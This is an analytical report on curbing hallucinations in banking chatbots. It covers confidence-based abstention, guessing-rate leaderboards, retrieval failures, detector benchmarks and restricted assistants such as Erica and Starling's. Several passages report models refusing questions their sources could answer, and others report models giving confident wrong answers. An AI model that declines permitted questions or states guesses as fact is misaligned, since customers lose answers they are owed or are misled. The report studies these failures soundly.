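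The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. A small language model judged whether each reply abstained. It agreed with human raters 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

The models often wrote doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which detected internally that a problem had no solution but did not state this. A firm could scan the reasoning for doubt, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that doing so also flagged more replies to questions the model should have answered.

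The suspected cause of the problem is rewards for definite, checkable answers. *TruthRL* supports this. It used reinforcement learning to train two versions of the same model, and only the version trained with the two-outcome reward stopped declining to answer. The reward therefore seems to matter more than step-by-step reasoning.

Both ordinary and reasoning models also abstained more when a system prompt described the situations in which they should, with few additional unnecessary refusals. A firm that uses another company's model can write such a prompt without doing any training.

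### Whether confidence controls the decision to decline

Better calibration will reduce errors only if a model's confidence affects what it does. A model could instead learn to decline certain topics or phrases, however confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, tested whether confidence affects models' behavior in four phases, using 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions.

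In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers, and the researchers recorded their confidence. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. In the second phase, the models got the same questions but could also decline to answer. GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it declined far better than the questions' difficulty, their wording or the availability of relevant information did. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

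In the third phase, the researchers changed the confidence signal directly. They took the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, on questions it had answered confidently and subtracted its activations on questions it had answered with little confidence. Adding this difference to the model's activations as it processed a new question made it act more confident, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest change towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest change towards high confidence.

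This is the best evidence in the study that confidence causes the behaviour. However, the researchers chose the two groups of questions by comparing Gemma's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option to decline, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect a tendency to decline. In their analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for about 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence accounted for 26%.

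In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. They declined more as the threshold rose, but did not follow it exactly. When the stated threshold was only about 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer at 80% confidence. In contrast, Kalai and colleagues found that leading models answered too often when the prompt stated penalties. Gemma hardly reacted to the original prompt until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. A bank that writes a threshold into its assistant's instructions should measure the confidence level below which the assistant actually declines.

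A model that uses its confidence to decide when to answer may still decline many questions it would have got right. Between the first two phases, GPT-4o's right answers fell by 33.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 22.9, so it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, compared with 69% of those it answered. That is a poor result, although the prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one. Gemma's results were similar. Moving from the least to the most cautious setting cut the share of questions it answered from 93% to 33.5%, but raised its accuracy on those questions only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

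The models' stated confidence also predicted when they would decline, even after controlling for token probabilities. It was a worse guide to whether they were right, though. Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence might therefore improve its decisions about when to decline too, but the study did not test this.

### How often leading models guess

The models in these experiments are small or old. For current models, the most useful comparison is *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions it answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly. This measures how often the model guesses when it does not know.

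The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score, and the range for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on its second place in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%.

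| Model (reasoning effort) | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–79% | 59% | 12–20% | 14–24% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered most of the questions correctly, so its 59% guessing rate is not the share of all questions it got wrong. The models still differed widely in how often the answers they gave were wrong, from about one in five for Claude Opus 5.5 to one in 25 for Gemini 4 Argon in this test.

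Which model is best depends on how serious an error is. Artificial Analysis subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and on that scoring Gemini 4 Carbon leads the October models with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Gemini 4 Argon with 46. If each wrong answer lost nine points instead, Argon would lead with about 29 points, followed by Carbon with about 16 and Claude Opus 5.5 with about −91.

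A low guessing rate does not prove that a model knows much. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The test also does not measure how many declined questions a model would have answered correctly. Gemini 4 Argon declined about half of the questions, and some of those refusals may have been unnecessary. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high, which fits the AbstentionBench result, though it is only one model.

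When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. All the models in the table now give far more right answers than wrong ones. Part of that change may be due to the October update (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which removed some questions, added others and corrected ambiguous ones.

This is a general test, not a finance one. The original version had 6,000 questions in six broad domains, and a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. They test recall, whereas a bank's assistant would normally have access to the bank's documents. They also have definite answers, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would ask a customer for a missing detail.

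### Qualifying one claim instead of the whole reply

Declining is a blunt response to a reply that is mostly right. Take a customer who asks how to withdraw £5,000 from a pension. The scheme and its rules here are invented. A typical assistant might add a blanket disclaimer:

> You can make one withdrawal a year, and the money arrives within ten working days. Plans opened before 2015 pay a £150 charge. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

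A reply with qualified wording puts the doubt where it belongs:

> You can make one withdrawal a year, and the money arrives within ten working days. I think plans opened before 2015 pay a £150 charge, but I'm not certain, so it's worth checking your plan's terms before you withdraw.

Suppose the model has a 98% chance of being right about each of the first two rules and a 60% chance of being right about the charge. If the errors are independent, the whole reply has a 58% chance of being correct. An assistant that declined to give any reply with less than a 90% chance of being correct would withhold all three statements, including two that are almost certainly right. An assistant that gave the reply with a single confidence figure of 58% would cast doubt on all three. The second reply above leaves the customer with only the charge to check.

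Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to express its confidence in long-form answers. They judge the model's replies by having a reader use them to estimate the probability of possible answers to related questions. The replies are well calibrated if those estimates match how often the answers are right. Asking people for every estimate during training would be too expensive, so the researchers used a simulated reader instead.

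Readers' estimates were better calibrated than when they used strong models trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate or more accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. It also held for scientific questions unlike those used in training and, in a simulated evaluation, for claims throughout short biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. These results are encouraging for long answers about pensions or mortgages, but neither test involved a customer making a financial decision.

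The uncertainty marker that Guo and colleagues trained a model to write could serve a similar purpose. The model placed its first marker at many different points in its reasoning, not just near the end, so a developer could use the markers to decide which statement to qualify. Guo and colleagues also combined the markers with a probe of the model's activations to choose which answers would trigger a document search. This method selected 128 of 848 wrong answers before training and 576 of 653 after it. Of all the answers selected after training, 83% were wrong.

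Putting such a signal into ordinary words loses some precision. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on expressing doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The word also suggests a higher probability when the consequence is more serious, so "a charge is possible" and "a tax penalty is possible" may convey different probabilities. The review's own tests of five commercial models found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases, the models used confident wording more often when they were wrong.

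Misplaced doubt could be worse than a blanket disclaimer. If the £150 charge was right and the ten-day rule was wrong, the second pension reply would lead the customer to check the charge and make the rule look safer by comparison. A developer therefore has to test the wording claim by claim. Even then, the wording can qualify only what the reply mentions. Neither version of the pension reply covers whether the withdrawal is taxable, so a customer who needed to know that would get no warning.

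## Trials of retrieval grounding and automatic checks

Retrieval grounding can give a model facts it lacks, which training it to decline or hedge does not do. A program searches the firm's documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them. A firm can also have a second program automatically check the answer against those passages before the customer sees it.

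### One question, step by step

Suppose a customer in the third year of a five-year fixed-rate mortgage owes £150,000 and asks, "What will it cost me to pay off £20,000 early?" In this invented example, the bank charges 3% on early repayments that year but lets customers repay up to 10% of the balance each year free of charge. The customer can therefore repay £15,000 free, and the 3% charge on the other £5,000 is £150.

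A bank first splits its documents into short passages. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, recently ran trials with local banks. Its *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes splitting a loan agreement by clause rather than at a fixed number of characters, because a cut in the wrong place can separate a charge from its exception. One bank in the trials collected pages with a program that followed every link on its public website. This makes the collection complete, but it would also pick up old pages that nobody had taken down.

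Next comes the search. An embedding model turns each passage, and the customer's question, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A common measure of how close a question $q$ is to a passage $d$ is

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This measures whether a passage is about the same subject, but not whether it applies to this customer. The bank's tracker mortgage may have terms in almost the same words, so they will score almost as high. Follow-up questions cause trouble too. "And if I wait until June?" contains little to search for, so the system has to rewrite it as a complete question.

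The system then ranks the passages and keeps the best few, perhaps ten. The model writes an answer from these and cites its source. In the HKMA's example, a chatbot states the penalty for early withdrawal from a fixed deposit (60 days' interest) and cites the document version and paragraph number. Finally, the checking program accepts or blocks the answer.

Each row of the table shows the result if one thing goes wrong.

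| Step | What goes wrong | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting and storing | An outdated page gives a free allowance of 5% | £375 |
| Search | The search returns the terms of the tracker mortgage, which has no charge | £0 |
| Ranking | The passage about the free allowance comes eleventh | £600 |
| Answering | The model reads the second-year rate, 4%, from the table | £200 |
| Checking | The search found nothing relevant, the model assumed a typical 2% charge, and the check let it through | £400 |

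A check against the retrieved passages could catch only the last two errors. In the first three rows, the answer agrees with passages that are outdated, about another product or incomplete. A citation has the same limit, although a customer who opens the source might notice the word "tracker". A citation also doesn't guarantee that the model read the source correctly, since Nandula found many genuine quotations attached to wrong figures. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) therefore counts an answer as right on one of its tests only if it is correct and cites at least one passage known to support it.

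### FinanceBench and the cost of a bad search

The effect of retrieval is clearest when the same model answers the same questions but gets the documents in different ways. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues made this comparison in *FinanceBench* (2023), a test of 10,231 questions about the filings of 40 US companies. They ran four models in 16 configurations on a sample of 150 questions and marked all 2,400 answers by hand.

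The counts below come from Confino (2023), *A startup tested if ChatGPT and other AI chatbots could understand SEC filings*. In the "shared store" rows, the model received passages from a search across all of the roughly 360 filings.

| Model and set-up | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, shared store | 29 | 104 | 17 | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, shared store | 29 | 20 | 101 | 41% |
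| GPT-4-Turbo, whole filing | 118 | 26 | 6 | 18% |
| Claude 2, whole filing | 114 | 32 | 4 | 22% |

When GPT-4-Turbo was given the page containing the evidence, it answered 128 questions correctly. So of its 121 failures with the shared store, about 99 came from the search and 22 from reading or calculating. The often-quoted 81% failure rate for GPT-4-Turbo therefore mainly reflects a simple search program from 2023. It also combines 20 wrong answers with 101 refusals, which do much less harm. Llama 2 gave the same number of right answers with the shared store but five times as many wrong ones.

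When given the whole filing, GPT-4-Turbo answered 144 questions instead of 49, and each answer was much more likely to be right. Confino notes that this seemed to come with more wrong answers, and their number did rise from 20 to 26.

The models also did better when each filing had its own store, because the search could not return another company's figures. Kannappan, the head of Patronus AI, the startup behind the test, called this impractical for a company with 10,000 documents. A bank may be able to get the same benefit more easily, because it knows which mortgage a logged-in customer holds and can limit the search to that product's terms.

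Recent scores are hard to compare with those from 2023 because researchers now use different subsets of the questions and often have a language model do the marking. In *FinVerify* (2026), an assistant without any checks got 45 of 67 FinanceBench questions right (67%). Search remains a weak point. *FinSAgent* (2026) reports retrieval coverage of 80 out of 100 on FinanceBench for its best configuration, even with about 35 passages per question, and 76 for the full system. One reason for the difficulty, according to *Bad Genius* (2026), is that an agent must first find the right company and period among many similar filings.

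Today's models can take in a whole filing, which averages about 117,000 tokens according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), but this helps only if the system has the right filing. On a newer test of corporate finance tasks, *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a purpose-built finance agent scored 0.77 for accuracy, GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.56. The two general models were set to low reasoning effort, and stronger models have come out since.

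### Detecting errors in Korean financial dialogues

Most tests of automatic checks supply the passages instead of requiring a search for them, so they measure only whether a checker can compare an answer with a text. One of the most detailed tests is the benchmark that Cho and colleagues built alongside their field test of a Korean chatbot.

The researchers started with documents from Korea's financial regulator and consumer agency. GPT-4o wrote both the customer's and the assistant's turns in 202 dialogues of four to eight turns, in which later questions often depended on earlier ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each inserted one error into a copy of every dialogue, changing as few words as possible, and people reviewed the results. This gave 404 replies with errors and 404 without. The errors were the five types found in the field test: contradictory, unverifiable and irrelevant answers,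 false acceptances and false refusals. To create a false acceptance, the researchers kept the answer but replaced its ten supporting passages with similar ones that did not contain it.

The table shows how well some general models did as detectors when they only had to say whether a reply contained an error.

| Detector | Errors caught | Flags that were correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
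| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 85% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 52% | 54% |

Llama 3.1 8B caught nearly all the hallucinations, but only because it flagged almost every reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 11% of good replies. If a bank used Gemini to check 1,000 answers, of which 220 were hallucinations, as in the field test, it would catch about 185 of them and block 87 good answers. Of the 728 answers that reached customers, 35 would be wrong, or about 5%. That would be a large improvement on 22%, if the detector did as well on a live model's errors as on inserted ones.

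GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant answers that GPT-4o had written but only 41% of Gemini's, which were subtler. In one of Gemini's, the question was when monitoring of preparations for a rule would begin, and the reply gave the date the rule took effect, which was true and came from the right document. Larger versions of Qwen3 were better at catching wrong numbers but hardly better at catching confused financial terms, such as "credit loan" for "mortgage loan".

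### Why refusals are hard to judge

A second task asked the detector to sort replies into four classes. The table shows the share of each class that it labelled correctly.

| Detector | Good answer | Hallucination | False refusal | Justified refusal | All replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 81% | 90% | 35% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 82% | 77% | 60% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 68% | 0% | 94% | 69% |
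| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 99% | 45% | 50% | 48% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned on labels | 98% | 76% | 17% | 69% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned on labels and reasons | 97% | 86% | 65% | 85% | 90% |

GPT-5 treated any refusal as a fault, so it recognised most false refusals but only about a third of the justified ones. Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite, recognising 94% of the justified refusals but none of the false ones. Neither model was really checking whether the passages contained the answer. Checking a refusal is harder than checking a statement, because one supporting sentence is enough to confirm a statement, while a refusal is justified only if none of the ten passages contains the answer.

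The best detector was the small model that Cho and colleagues tuned on 2,624 examples. Each example included a short explanation that first established whether the passages contained an answer and then judged the reply. Training took about four hours on eight graphics processors. Overall accuracy was 89.6% with the explanations and 82.2% without them.

The tuned model had an advantage over the general ones because the same procedure produced the errors in its training examples and in the test, although the documents came from different institutions. With the two refusal classes combined, refusals were the weakest point of most models, but the untuned Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on hallucinations. The tuned model did worse on false refusals than on the other refusal class. These results do not quite support Cho and colleagues' conclusion that justified abstention is the weakest point of every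 model. Each refusal class has only 52 cases, so these percentages are also rough.

A bank that used a detector like GPT-5 to grade its assistant would penalise the assistant for correctly saying it had no answer. The two models that Cho and colleagues tested as assistants need opposite corrections. On questions from the error-free dialogues, GPT-4o refused 186 times although the passages contained the answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so three times. But Gemini answered 44 questions whose passages lacked the answer, apparently out of 52, and GPT-4o answered 14. Kamble and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave models an irrelevant document or none at all.

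### Which errors detectors miss

In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) tested hallucination detectors on long US company filings. They took passages of about 500 tokens, had a Llama model write a faithful and a hallucinated answer to a question about each, and then surrounded each passage with up to 30,000 tokens of other text from real filings. Detection got worse as the text grew longer. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on similar examples substantially improved its detection.

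*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) found a length bias in the test. Its hallucinated answers average 77 words and its faithful ones 35. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers have more than 55 words and three quarters of the faithful ones have fewer, so a rule that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would be right about 75% of the time without using the filing. A detector fine-tuned on such data might learn to rely partly on length.

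Chen and colleagues also had a model write new hallucinations of nine types, using 454 questions. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of them were hallucinations. The table shows how many of these a detector based on a language model missed. The examples are invented and concern the mortgage question.

| Type of error | Missed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the general style of PHANTOM | 47% | A long, loosely worded misstatement of the terms |
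| Faulty reasoning | 38% | Applying the 3% to the whole £20,000 despite the allowance |
| Departing from the instruction | 29% | Explaining how to remortgage instead |
| Unsupported inference | 26% | "So the bank will probably waive the charge" |
| Invented chain of reasoning | 24% | Justifying the charge by a cost the terms never mention |
| Wrong name | 18% | Naming another lender |
| Wrong date or period | 11% | Saying that the charge ends a year early |
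| Wrong number | 7% | 4% instead of 3% |
| Invented regulation | 5% | Citing a rule that does not exist |

The detector was good at spotting changed numbers but much worse at spotting bad inferences. In most categories, it was also more likely to miss answers that differed more from the correct one. This is a problem for customer service, where the field test of the Korean chatbot found many more invented details than wrong numbers. Unlike Ji and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that document length made no difference.

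They then rewrote the detector's instructions so that it first decided whether an answer was hallucinated and then chose the type of hallucination. Accuracy on the first decision rose from 80.2% to 95.6%. But about 89% of the test answers were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would have been about 89% accurate, better than the original detector. The new instructions also had the detector compare each answer with the correct one, which a bank that needed a detector would not have.

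According to Chen and colleagues, *FinGround* (2026) splits an answer into separate claims and checks each kind, such as numbers, dates and regulations, with a different method. This could help with long replies that are mostly right. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested detectors that receive facts from a database along with the text. Chen and colleagues report that adding irrelevant database facts cut one measure of detection quality by as much as 84%, because the language models relied more on the database than on the text.

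### The claim of a 92% cut

The title of Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, says that its method "cuts hallucination rate by 92%". The method, called ECLIPSE, starts by sampling ten answers to a question and measuring how much they disagree. It then measures how far the supplied evidence $E$ raises the model's probability for the answer $A$ to the question $Q$:

$$\Delta L = \log p(A \mid Q, E) - \log p(A \mid Q)$$

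If a filing reports revenue of $81.8 billion, the model might give that figure a probability of 0.001 without the filing and 0.9 with it, so $\Delta L$ is about 6.8. For a false answer of $94.2 billion, the probability might rise only from 0.001 to 0.002, so $\Delta L$ is about 0.7. A simple statistical model combines $\Delta L$ with six other measurements to estimate the probability that the answer is a hallucination.

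Singha tested the method using GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 questions, each with one correct answer and one deliberately altered answer. The alterations included changing a number by 10% to 50% and swapping a name, for example. The method's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.50, or chance level, for the disagreement measure alone.

The 92% applies when the system accepts only the 60 of 200 answers (30%) that it rates most reliable. Two of those 60 were hallucinations (3.3%), compared with 26 (43.3%) when the disagreement measure was used to select 60 answers. When the system accepted 90% of answers, 44.4% of those were hallucinations. No detector could have done better at that rate, because 100 of the 200 answers were false by design, and even if all 20 rejected answers were false, 80 of the 180 accepted answers would be too.

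The comparison is also weak because the disagreement measure is calculated from fresh answers to the question, and both versions of each answer share the same question and evidence. The measure could therefore barely distinguish the two versions, and would have scored about 0.50 no matter how useful it might be in service.

The figure would probably not hold for a bank's assistant, mainly because the false answers were not GPT-3.5-turbo's own replies. A model would be expected to give a low probability to a number that somebody else has altered. When a model misreads a table itself, the evidence may lead it to give the wrong number a high probability, and $\Delta L$ would then be high too. Wang's tests on company reports found many such errors, which models repeated every time. An outdated page would have the same effect, and Singha acknowledges that the method does not protect against evidence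 that is consistent but false.

Errors are also rarer in a good service than in this test. At the threshold Singha chose, the detector caught 93% of the false answers and flagged about 22% of the right ones. If it did as well on 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, it would catch about 46 false answers and flag about 209 right ones, so more than four in five flags would be false alarms.

The method needs token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. The AUROC fell to 0.59 with rough substitutes for them and a different model, Claude 3 Haiku. Singha leaves naturally occurring hallucinations to future research and fairly describes the work as a controlled study of a mechanism, which the title should have reflected.

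### Checks on answers that a model really gave

*FinVerify* comes closer to what a firm needs, because it tests a checker on an assistant's own right and wrong answers. The table compares the checker with a language model acting as a judge, using counts calculated from the published results.

| Test | FinVerify: errors blocked | FinVerify: right answers lost | Judge: errors blocked | Judge: right answers lost |
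| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XBRLFiling | 95 of 96 | 17 of 501 | 92 of 96 | 247 of 501 |
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 169 of 190 | 98 of 167 | 70 of 190 | 12 of 167 |
| FinanceBench, 67 questions | 18 of 22 | 16 of 45 | 12 of 22 | 22 of 45 |
| FinQA | 44 of 93 | 86 of 483 | 67 of 93 | 333 of 483 |
| TAT-QA | 11 of 54 | 40 of 541 | 39 of 54 | 338 of 541 |

The judge would have been a poor choice on most of these tests. On FinQA, it rejected more than two-thirds of the right answers. *FinVerify* did better overall, but on FinQA and TAT-QA it rejected two to four right answers for every error it blocked. That is worthwhile if an error costs a customer £90 and a right answer is worth £10, but not if the two amounts are equal.

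On the FinanceBench questions, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 67% to 88%. The published coverage of 75% includes answers that the checker rejected. A customer would have received an answer to only 33 of the 67 questions (49%).

The best result by far came on XBRLFiling. US companies use XBRL to attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their filings. If the labels explain the result, a bank could expect similar success with fees and rates stored in a database, but less with conditions that exist only in prose.

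### What Hong Kong's banks tried

The HKMA's trials involved ten banks and 15 projects, including customer chatbots, fraud detection and credit assessment. They show what banks do about hallucinations but provide little information on how well those measures work.

The banks usually began with prompting. Some told the model to use only the supplied factsheet and then list the sentences that supported its answer. The banks generally found that prompts alone did not produce consistently good answers, so they added retrieval, fine-tuning or both. Retrieval helped ground the answers but made them slower.

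One bank also set its model's temperature between 0.1 and 0.3 to make its choice of words less random. This makes answers more consistent, but a model that has learned an outdated fee will repeat it more consistently too. The low temperature also hides disagreement between repeated answers, which could have signaled an error, unless the bank samples separately at a higher temperature.

Most of the measured results concern speed and user satisfaction. Banks cut the time to prepare reports of suspicious transactions by 30% to 80%, and users rated 86% of outputs favourably. In one project, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised two measures of similarity to expert-written reports from below 0.02 to above 0.86. These measures count shared words and phrases, so a report with the wrong amount could still score highly.

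The HKMA recommends hallucination rate as a measure for chatbots but publishes no such rate from before or after any of these remedies. HSBC (2025) says its internal trials, which used simulated conversations, confirmed that a chatbot could handle customer interactions without passing them to staff. HSBC also gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot handled the conversations correctly or failed to pass on those that needed staff.

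One bank's solution is worth testing properly. The bank had found that details such as product names in the training data made its model less accurate, so it trained the model to write placeholders instead. A program then replaced each placeholder with the current value from a database. In the mortgage example, the model would write a tag for the third-year charge and the program would insert 3%. The model could not misread the charge or reproduce an outdated one, but it could still choose the tag for the wrong mortgage.

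## Restricting what an assistant may answer

A firm can limit what a model writes, rather than use a detector to find errors in its finished answers. For instance, it can have staff write the replies or keep the assistant off certain subjects. Some of these limits rule out a type of error completely, which no detector does, but they also leave some customers without an answer.

### Five kinds of limit

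The table runs from the tightest limit to the loosest. A firm can combine several of them.

| Limit | Faults it removes | Faults it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program picks from replies that staff have approved | Facts and rules that a model makes up | Replies to the wrong question, outdated replies, replies that do not fit the customer |
| A model writes the answer, but only on listed topics | Errors on all other topics | Every kind of fault on the listed topics |
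| A calculator or account query supplies the figures | Most arithmetic errors and invented balances | The wrong sum done correctly, and errors in the surrounding text |
| The assistant may not make personal recommendations | Unsuitable recommendations, if the ban works | False facts, and true general answers that do not fit the customer |
| The assistant hands over to staff on set triggers | Errors in the conversations that trigger it | Errors that trigger nothing |

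Approved replies depend on a classifier, a program that estimates which of the listed requests a message matches. If a customer asks "Can I get £5,000 out of my one-year account?", the classifier might assign a 55% probability to "early withdrawals" and 35% to "cash machine limits". If no request reaches a minimum probability set by the firm, the assistant asks the customer to choose or offers a member of staff. If the classifier wrongly picks cash machines, the customer reads about daily limits and may conclude that the account allows withdrawals. Checking the reply against the bank's documents would not catch this mistake, because the statement about limits is true.

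A ban on personal recommendations is harder to enforce than a list of topics because an answer can recommend something implicitly, as in "Most people in your position choose the fixed account." The ban can also make the assistant less likely to ask about the customer's circumstances.

An assistant can hand a customer over to a person when the customer asks for one, repeats a question or raises a sensitive subject such as bereavement, or when the assistant's confidence score is low. Letting customers ask for a person helps those who are stuck in a loop, but customers who believe a false answer are unlikely to ask, so they need one of the other triggers.

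### Erica's library of replies

Bank of America's Erica, launched in 2018, relies mainly on approved replies. According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, Erica matches each request to one of more than 700 "intents" (the bank's term for approved answers and workflows) and does not use a large language model. When a customer types "I want to send Jorge $20", Erica finds Jorge in the contact list, fills in the payment and asks the customer to confirm it.

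When customers type a question, Erica shows them a list of common questions and they pick the closest. This is a good safeguard against classifier errors, because customers can see which question the reply will answer. If none fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers to connect the customer to a member of staff, who receives the transcript.

Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's chief technology and information officer, told American Banker that being wrong 2% of the time would be unacceptable. The bank has not published an error rate that would show whether Erica meets this standard. *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025), published by the bank, states that more than 98% of users find the information they need, but it does not explain how the bank measured this. The figure might include customers who left satisfied after reading the answer to a different question from the one they asked.

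The bank's interaction count is also easy to misread as a count of questions. Bank of America's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports 20.6 million users and nearly 700 million interactions in 2025. Customers start with a typed question only about 40% of the time, and otherwise go to a page of alerts and spending insights. If the same share applies to interactions, about 280 million began with a question. A 2% error rate on those would mean 5.6 million wrong answers a year.

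Bank of America reports that a version of Erica for corporate clients resolves about 43% of inquiries without staff. That figure measures only how many inquiries the assistant handles, and handing many of them to staff is not a fault if staff answer them correctly.

Keeping a library of answers current takes continual work. The bank reports more than 75,000 updates to Erica since launch, roughly 30 a day, though it does not say how many changed a reply. A related tool for the bank's wealth advisers has about 10,000 answers, which staff refresh once a year and update more often when needed. For example, an answer about a tax limit would need changing on the day the limit changed.

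Language models could make this work cheaper without writing directly to customers. The bank is testing generative AI that drafts answers for the advisers' tool, and a person approves each one. PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* reports that the bank also gives generative AI to customer service staff. An employee can then question an answer before passing it on.

An FCA experiment gives some support to this use. In *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain financial terms in simple language. FCA staff gave more than 90% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 on accuracy and three other criteria. The best explanations had a reading age of 9 or 10, compared with 14 to 16 for the original definitions. A few explanations were inaccurate, but a reviewer could remove those before they entered the library.

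### When a web page works better

A restricted chatbot may not help people even if its replies are accurate. In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues had people choose a savings account in a simulation. One group could read a page of questions and answers, another could use a chatbot, and a third had both. The chatbot offered only preset questions, with replies that a language model had written in advance.

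People who had only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account than either of the other groups. Most of them used the chatbot little, so they saw less information, but even heavy users did worse than people with the page. This may be because a page shows every question at once, including ones a customer would not think to ask, such as whether the account allows withdrawals.

The researchers call these results exploratory and specific to this setting. The results suggest that a bank should compare any restricted chatbot with an ordinary help page. They do not show that a less restricted assistant would have done better, because the researchers did not test a chatbot that let people type their own questions.

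### Starling Assistant and its smart tools

Starling, a UK app-based bank, gives a language model more freedom. *Starling launches UK's first Agentic AI financial assistant* (Starling Bank, 2026) describes an optional assistant, built on Google's Gemini, that answers questions about the customer's account, gives general banking guidance and carries out tasks such as setting up savings transfers.

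An earlier Starling tool, Spending Intelligence, is much more restricted. According to Starling Bank's *How Starling uses AI*, the AI only works out what the customer is asking, and the bank finds the answer in the customer's spending history, which the AI cannot see. If someone asks how much they spent on takeaways last month, the AI cannot invent the total, but it could still misunderstand the question, for instance by treating "last month" as the past 30 days.

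Starling Assistant can read account and transaction data on its own while it performs a task, but it asks the customer to confirm certain actions, such as moving money into a "Space", Starling's name for a savings pot. Customers can catch a wrong amount on the confirmation screen only if they know what the amount should be.

Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026) gives the example of an owner who says "Put 20% of last month's earnings aside for VAT", the UK sales tax. The assistant calculates the amount from the account history and moves the money. If the business took £12,000 including VAT at 20%, the tax in those sales is £2,000, but 20% of the takings is £2,400. The assistant would have followed the instruction correctly and set aside £400 too much. If some customers had paid into an account at another bank, it might set aside too little.

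In August 2026, Starling Bank added "smart tools", including a student budget planner and a guide to Making Tax Digital, the UK's system of digital tax records. Each tool performs a specific task and has pre-programmed prompts, according to Starling Bank's *Starling to release weekly 'smart tools' that supercharge money management* (2026). This makes testing easier, because the bank knows how the conversation will begin. But the prompts set only the customer's opening request, so the model can still give an outdated rule unless the bank also presets the reply.

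The tax guide handles this risk fairly well. It asks about the user's income, which it needs in order to answer. It then tells them when they are likely to have to join the system, which marks the date as uncertain, and directs them to the tax authority's website to check. The guide will need regular updates, since the income threshold falls from £50,000 to £30,000 in April 2027.

Starling planned to release a tool every week for the rest of 2026, which leaves little time to test each one. It also plans to let customers build their own tools, and it could not test all of those in advance.

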